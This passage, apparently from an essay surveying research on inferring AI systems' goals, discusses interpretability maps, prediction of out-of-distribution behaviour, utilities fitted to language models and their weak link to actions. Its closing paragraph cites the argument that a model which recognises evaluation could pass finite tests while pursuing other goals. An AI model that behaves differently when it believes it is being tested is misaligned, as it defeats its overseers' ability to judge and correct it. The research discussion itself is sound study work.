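Goodman's account of logic suggests how to use such judgements anyway. We accept a rule of logic because it fits the particular inferences we accept, and we give up an inference when it conflicts with a rule we are less willing to give up. We revise both until they agree, a method John Rawls later named reflective equilibrium. We could test assumptions about planners against clear cases of mistakes in the same way. But people from different cultures might end up with different assumptions, and for an AI system we have few clear cases to start from.

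| Restriction | What it excludes | What it leaves open | Best justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals must be about outcomes | Systems that care only about their own actions | Which variables count as outcomes, and in how much detail | Training that rewarded those outcomes |
| Descriptions must be short | Goals that merely list the behaviour | The language, and the reversed goal | Success in prediction |
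| Maps must be linear | Maps that fix the answer to each swap separately | Parasite features and rival algorithms | How the network's layers use activations |
| The planner must have a known form | Goals that this planner would pursue differently | Rewards that lead this planner to the same behaviour | Human agreement for people, and knowledge of the design for machines |

Of the four restrictions, I think the one to linear maps has the most support apart from our preferences, because anyone can check what a layer does with its activations. The choice of a language has the least, unless we know a lot about how the system learned.

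### Why goals depend on the reading of networks

When a system's behaviour doesn't determine its goal, we can look inside the system, as Armstrong and Mindermann suggested for the poker player Alice. But to look for a goal inside a network, we need a map from its activations to variables such as "value of this option". Geiger and colleagues warn that if we are too lax about which maps we allow, we will find too many representations.

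Combining two of the triviality results shows exactly how many planner-reward pairs a network implements. A planner and a reward together form an algorithm that first computes the reward for each action and then uses the planner to choose one. Every pair that fits a policy gives the same action in every state, so all these algorithms solve the same task. If a network follows the policy and meets the other assumptions of Sutter and colleagues' theorem, it implements every one of these algorithms that it is large enough to hold. Without a restriction on maps, looking inside a network that settles in A would therefore not narrow down its goal. We could find that its goal is to be in A and it succeeds, but we could equally find that its goal is to be in B and it always fails, or that it has no goal.

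Anyone who hopes to settle a question about a network's goals by looking inside it first needs to work out how to read it. With a good restriction on maps, and tests that exclude parasite features, we might learn that the network assigns a number to each option and takes the option with the highest number. That would be progress, because a network that only looked up an action for each room would have no such numbers.

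Restricting the maps to linear ones, or even to rotations and reflections, would not settle whether the numbers measure how good the options are or how bad. Multiplying a number by −1 is linear and preserves lengths, so either restriction allows us to reverse the sign. With the sign reversed, the network takes the option with the lowest number, and every swap gives the result that this algorithm predicts. To choose between the two readings, we still have to assume that the network takes the option it values most.

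That assumption may be little more than a definition of "values" for a simple machine, but for a person it is a substantive claim. Finding a number in a smoker's brain that was highest for lighting another cigarette would not settle whether the smoker wanted to smoke.

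## Do restricted claims predict anything new?

Correct predictions support a restriction, but some predictions are much easier to get right than others. Suppose a shopper always buys the cheapest coffee, which the shop keeps on the bottom shelf. The claim that she wants to save money, fitted to half of her receipts, predicts the other half perfectly. So does the claim that she reaches for the bottom shelf out of habit. The second half can't separate the two claims because the cheapest coffee was on the bottom shelf for those purchases too. To separate them, we need to see what she buys after the shop moves the cheapest coffee to the top shelf.

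Testing on held-out examples of the same kind rules out descriptions that have only memorised the data, but not wrong accounts of a real regularity. Sutter and colleagues' non-linear maps scored almost perfectly on new swaps even when the language model had random weights, and failed only when the researchers introduced new names. A description that copies behaviour can't predict anything about a new kind of situation. For example, we can't write down the indicator reward for a new situation until we know what the policy does there.

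### Predicting a language model's mistakes

The best evidence that readings of a network can pass the harder test comes from Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They took algorithms that earlier work had proposed for five tasks and used linear maps to locate the algorithms' variables in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using only familiar prompts. They then changed the prompts in ways that shouldn't matter, such as using a different currency format, and tried to predict which of the model's answers would be wrong.

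Their main method reuses the interchange intervention. In the task with Mary and John, the algorithm has a variable for the position of a name. To judge the model's answer to an unfamiliar sentence, the researchers copy the variable's value from that sentence into several familiar ones that the model completes correctly. If the outputs change as the algorithm implies, the variable still works for the unfamiliar sentence, and the researchers predict that the model's answer is right.

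They compared this with two methods that ignore the algorithm. One uses the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gives its own answer. The other uses a probe trained on activations at the end of familiar prompts to tell right answers from wrong ones. The scores below are the chance that a method ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. Each cell gives the score on familiar prompts, then on changed ones.

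| Task | What changed | Confidence | Probe | Variable from the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? | Currency format | 0.793 → 0.631 | 0.955 → 0.627 | 0.907 → 0.856 |
| Indirect object | Language of the names | 0.935 → 0.767 | 0.822 → 0.607 | 0.999 → 0.997 |
| Multiple-choice questions | Added distraction | 0.810 → 0.770 | 0.804 → 0.694 | 0.785 → 0.810 |
| Following an instruction | Rephrased prompt | 0.682 → 0.739 | 0.940 → 0.648 | 0.919 → 0.772 |

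The probe was the best of the three methods on familiar price questions, but it did no better than confidence once the currency format changed. Across ten such changes, the method based on the algorithm came first in eight, and its average score was 13.84 per cent above that of earlier methods. It gained little on the multiple-choice questions. These cover 57 subjects and share only their format, so the researchers had only a very partial algorithm to use.

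These are real forecasts about a new kind of case, but they are modest. The method needs the activations from the new prompt, so it can't predict what the model will do before the prompt is run. It also predicts only whether the answer is right, and two rival algorithms might predict that equally well.

Huang and colleagues also found that some variables in early layers had near-perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, the score on swaps, but predicted the model's mistakes poorly. This is likely because the model computes them easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. When two locations score equally well on swaps, Huang and colleagues suggest preferring the one that better predicts the model's mistakes.

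### A lamp with two switches

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't guarantee that an abstraction will correctly predict the effects of new interventions. One critic of causal theories of interpretability showed this with a puzzle, adapted here to a lamp. Two switches always move together. The first works a relay that lights the lamp, and the second is connected to nothing. Suppose we claim instead that the second switch works the relay. This account gives the right result for both positions of the switches, and also when we force the relay on or off. By the usual definition, it is a valid abstraction of the circuit, but it gives the wrong result when someone flips one switch alone.

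A reader replied that the problem is completely general. Like addition and quus, two networks can agree on any finite list of inputs and differ on the next one, so any conclusion about new inputs needs an additional assumption. The critic agreed and found this unsurprising, but objected that the account is wrong about what lights the lamp even while the switches move together. Another reader suggested adding the condition "as long as the switches agree" to the account. The critic answered that the condition makes the account's predictions correct but doesn't make it a good explanation.

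The puzzle changes what Huang and colleagues' results are evidence of, but it doesn't count against them. The variables kept working when the prompts changed, which is a discovery about Llama that we couldn't have learned from any definition of implementation. Geiger and colleagues would accept this, since they think claims about implementation are best judged by how well they generalise and predict. With the lamp, we know which switch to flip, but in a language model, many features of the test prompts may always occur together without anyone noticing, and changing the currency or the language separates only some of them.

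### Predicting an agent whose goal we know

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much we could say about an agent's choices in a new environment if we knew what it maximises. They assume that the agent has a causal model of the world and picks the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model. They also assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning that its model is right about the effects of each decision in the environment where we have observed it, though it may be wrong about anything else.

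Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, to help as many patients as possible. In the training environment, treatment 1 helps 60 per cent of patients and treatment 0 helps 40 per cent. Two in five patients have healthy blood pressure, and treatment 1 helps all of them, while treatment 0 helps half. The hospital now wants to use the AI for people who also take a second drug, which gives everyone healthy blood pressure. Which treatment will the AI choose for them?

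We can work out the limits by dividing the patients into two groups. The drug doesn't affect those who had healthy blood pressure anyway, and they contribute 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.2 to the AI's preference for treatment 1. The other 60 per cent have never had healthy blood pressure. The AI may believe that, with the drug, treatment 1 would help all of them and treatment 0 none, or the reverse, so they can add anything from −0.6 to 0.6. The AI's preference for treatment 1 therefore lies between −0.4 and 0.8, and we can't rule out either choice. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that match exactly in the training environment. With the drug, treatment 1 helps 80 per cent of patients and treatment 0 helps 20 per cent in one model, but the figures are 40 and 80 per cent in the other.

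In general, let *p* be the share of cases that already had the new setting, and *g* the advantage of one decision over another in those cases. If the decisions don't affect the setting and the agent knows nothing else about the case, we can rule out the worse decision exactly when

*pg* > 1 − *p*.

If 80 per cent of patients had healthy blood pressure, with the same results from each treatment, the left side would be 0.4 and the right side 0.2. We could then be sure the AI would not choose treatment 0.

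Knowing an AI's goal therefore lets us make some predictions, but fewer than we might hope. In the original case, we even lose a prediction, because we would expect the AI to continue giving treatment 1 if we thought this was simply a habit, but knowing its goal means admitting that it may switch.

Watching the agent in more environments narrows the limits. If the agent learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not what, its past behaviour rules out nothing. The limits also depend heavily on the assumption that we know the agent's utility, yet most worries about the goals of AI systems are about differences between their measure of a good outcome and ours. Suppose the AI has its own measure of health, which agrees with ours at least 90 per cent of the time when ours counts a patient as healthy. Bellot and colleagues show that its preference for treatment 1 then lies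 between −0.64 and 0.82. If we know nothing about how the two measures are related, the limits are −1 and 1, the same as if we had never watched the AI.

### Agents that must have a model of their environment

The medical AI is hard to predict because we don't know its model of the world. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that anyone who can give an agent enough different goals can extract such a model from what it does. The proof assumes that for every goal, including sequences of up to *n* smaller goals, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The environment must be finite and fully visible to the agent, its rules must not change, and every state must be reachable from every other.

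The proof uses choices between two goals. Suppose the "switch" button in the two-room machine works only some of the time. We ask the machine either to have it work at most 30 times in 100 attempts or to have it work more than 30 times, and we arrange that the two alternatives begin with different actions. A competent machine starts on the one that is more likely to succeed. We repeat the question with other numbers, and the point where the machine changes its choice tells us roughly how often the button works. For a true probability P, the error is at most

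√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For example, if P is 0.5 and the agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent at goals with 101 steps, the estimate is within 0.1 of the truth.

Richens and colleagues prove that no similar theorem holds for agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action, because such an agent can be optimal without its behaviour revealing anything about the probabilities. Older results often let the map be adjusted to fit the agent, but here the same procedure works for every agent that meets the assumptions. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, they recovered the probabilities with a low average error, even though the agents failed completely at some goals and so broke the theorem's main assumption. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem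 to agents that can't see everything and to agents that act partly at random, though the models recovered from partly random agents are less accurate.

None of this reveals what an agent wants. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's goal, whereas here the experimenter supplies the goals and tries to infer the environment. An agent that can follow instructions to reach either room has to know how the buttons work, but that knowledge would be useful for any goal, including one it pursues when nobody gives it instructions. Richens and colleagues add that the theorem proves only that the policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

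The recovered model wouldn't settle the medical case either. It contains the probability of each next state, but Richens and colleagues point out that these probabilities usually don't determine which of two simultaneous variables affects the other. An agent can achieve new goals very well in a familiar hospital without its behaviour showing what it believes a change in blood pressure would do.

### Utility functions fitted to language models

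For language models, researchers have tried to find the goals directly by asking. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. They asked each question in both orders. They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and chose the numbers so that the probability of preferring x to y came as close as possible to

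Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ turns a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and the variances are 0.5 each, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

This claim could have turned out to be false. There are 124,750 pairs of outcomes and only 1,000 numbers to adjust, so most patterns of choice would fit badly. If a model chose at random, its preferences would be circular in a quarter of all triples of outcomes. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of triples were circular. As models got larger, the fit improved, and so did the match between the utility of a gamble and the average utility of its possible results.

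But a good fit shows that a model ranks outcomes consistently, which it could do without wanting any of them. An art valuer can rank 500 paintings by price without wanting to own one. Human writing contains a great deal about which outcomes people consider better, so a model trained on it could learn a consistent ranking from that. Models' utilities also become more alike as the models get larger, and Mazeika and colleagues suggest that shared training data is one cause.

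The one test of a different kind of case used open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60 per cent of the time. This is evidence that the ranking is not an artefact of the two-option format, although a model that names a painting is still only stating a preference.

Later work found that models' answers depend on the format of the question. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) had six models judge flights, apartments and hotels on behalf of a person whose tastes the researchers described. The judgements disagreed between types of question, so no single utility function could fit them all. However, judgements about someone else's preferences may be less stable than a model's own preferences. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found that most models prefer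 equal splits when they divide money, but that this changes when the researchers hide the social setting. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) proposes several conditions that choices should meet before anyone treats them as stable preferences. For example, a model that is indifferent between two options should choose each label half the time, so that a preference for the letter A is not mistaken for a preference about the world.

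Repeating the same procedure doesn't address this problem. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* reports that utilities fitted in repeated runs correlated at 0.94 with the original ones, and that linear probes could predict utilities from activations. The valuer's prices would be just as repeatable, and we might well be able to predict them from the valuer's brain activity.

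### From choices to actions

Economists distinguish stated preferences from revealed ones, which people show by what they do, and *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to language models. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) ran the clearest test of whether stated preferences lead to revealed ones. They fitted utilities for seven models in four areas, including countries whose people might be saved and possible government policies, and these utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices. Zhou and Ackerman then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the entry won. Each comparison paired the same task with an outcome the model had ranked high and one it had ranked low. Three other models judged the entries without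 seeing the outcomes.

| What differed between the two prompts | Share of comparisons won | Clear effects, out of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome instead of low-ranked | 51.2% | 0 |
| Strong appeal for effort instead of none | 76.8% | 25 |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" | 61.2% | 10 |

The last two rows rule out two simple explanations, that the models couldn't write any better and that the judges couldn't tell when they did. The models also did worse work for plainly harmful causes, winning only 40.5 per cent of comparisons against a prompt with no cause. So the outcomes had some influence on how well the models wrote, but the models' own detailed rankings did not.

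This is strong evidence against treating fitted utilities as a general motive, but weaker evidence that the models have no preferences. A good translator who prefers one charity to another may still work equally hard for both, and developers train models to do every task well. In the forum discussion *do llms have desires*, a reader pointed to another paper in which models' reports of motivation agreed with their choices. The researchers replied that they had kept the task constant and varied only the outcome. A model's report of how much it likes a task may just be a prediction of how well it will do.

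Other results are mixed. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that five leading models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. *Value Leakage* (2026), however, found that how long models persist at an agentic task that earns a donation depends on who receives the money. Both findings could be right if the models mainly react against recipients they have learned to avoid, as they did with Zhou and Ackerman's harmful causes.

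Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, required 20 models to carry out the tasks they picked, which made the choices less hypothetical. The models tended to prefer technical work to real estate, and explaining concepts to giving relationship advice. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. A choice with consequences is better evidence than a questionnaire answer, but this experiment tested which task a model picks, while Zhou and Ackerman's null result concerned what happens after the model has picked one.

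*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) came closer to predicting a new kind of case. Three models played three games in which a player's own interest conflicts with the common good. In one, each token a player contributes returns less than a token to that player but more than a token to the two players combined. The researchers estimated how much weight each model gave to its own payoff, the other player's payoff, inequality and the environment. At the same time, they estimated each model's planner, including how far it looks ahead, how noisy its choices are and how often it repeats its last move.

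Preferences fitted to a separate set of 15 choice tasks did not consistently predict play. But a description fitted to one game did help predict play in the others, which had different rules, as we would expect if it captured more than a habit in a single game. However, most of the models were instructed what to value, so the success may partly show that they follow the same instructions in each game. The result also depends on the assumed form of the planner, and on the researchers having told the models how the other player would behave.

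In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask a model for its probabilities as well as its decision, then look for the costs that best explain the decision given those probabilities. This avoids assuming that the model's beliefs are accurate, provided that it acts on the probabilities it states.

### Tests that would decide

A decisive test needs a rival description that fits the existing evidence equally well, and a case where the two descriptions predict different results. We also have to specify the map, the planner or the utilities before we see the result.

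A claim about which algorithm a network uses could let us predict a particular mistake. Suppose we claim that a network adds two-digit numbers using a variable for the carry. We could write the numbers in unusual formats until we find sums where that variable has the wrong value, and predict that the network's answer will be wrong by exactly 10. If the network doesn't use the variable, its answer will often be right. We should also try maps fitted to absurd algorithms, which ought to predict the mistakes less well.

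A test of a claimed reward has to distinguish a goal from a habit. The noisy two-room machine stays in A 80 per cent of the time. A reward for ending in A and a habit of pressing "stay" both predict that it will still do so just before a shutdown. If we swap what the two buttons do and give the machine time to learn the change, a machine that seeks A should start pressing "switch", while one with the habit should keep pressing "stay". If the machine can't learn, the reward adds nothing to a list of its actions. The test still relies on an assumption about the planner, because a machine that wants B and always chooses badly would behave like the one that seeks A throughout.

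If the utilities attributed to a language model are its own, they should predict how it divides limited time or money in a long task better than another model's utilities do, and better than a simple guess at what a helpful assistant would do. Cases where these predictions disagree are the most useful. The task shouldn't mention preferences or look like a test. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) argues that if a model can recognise when someone is evaluating it, good behaviour in any finite set of tests is compatible with different goals outside them.
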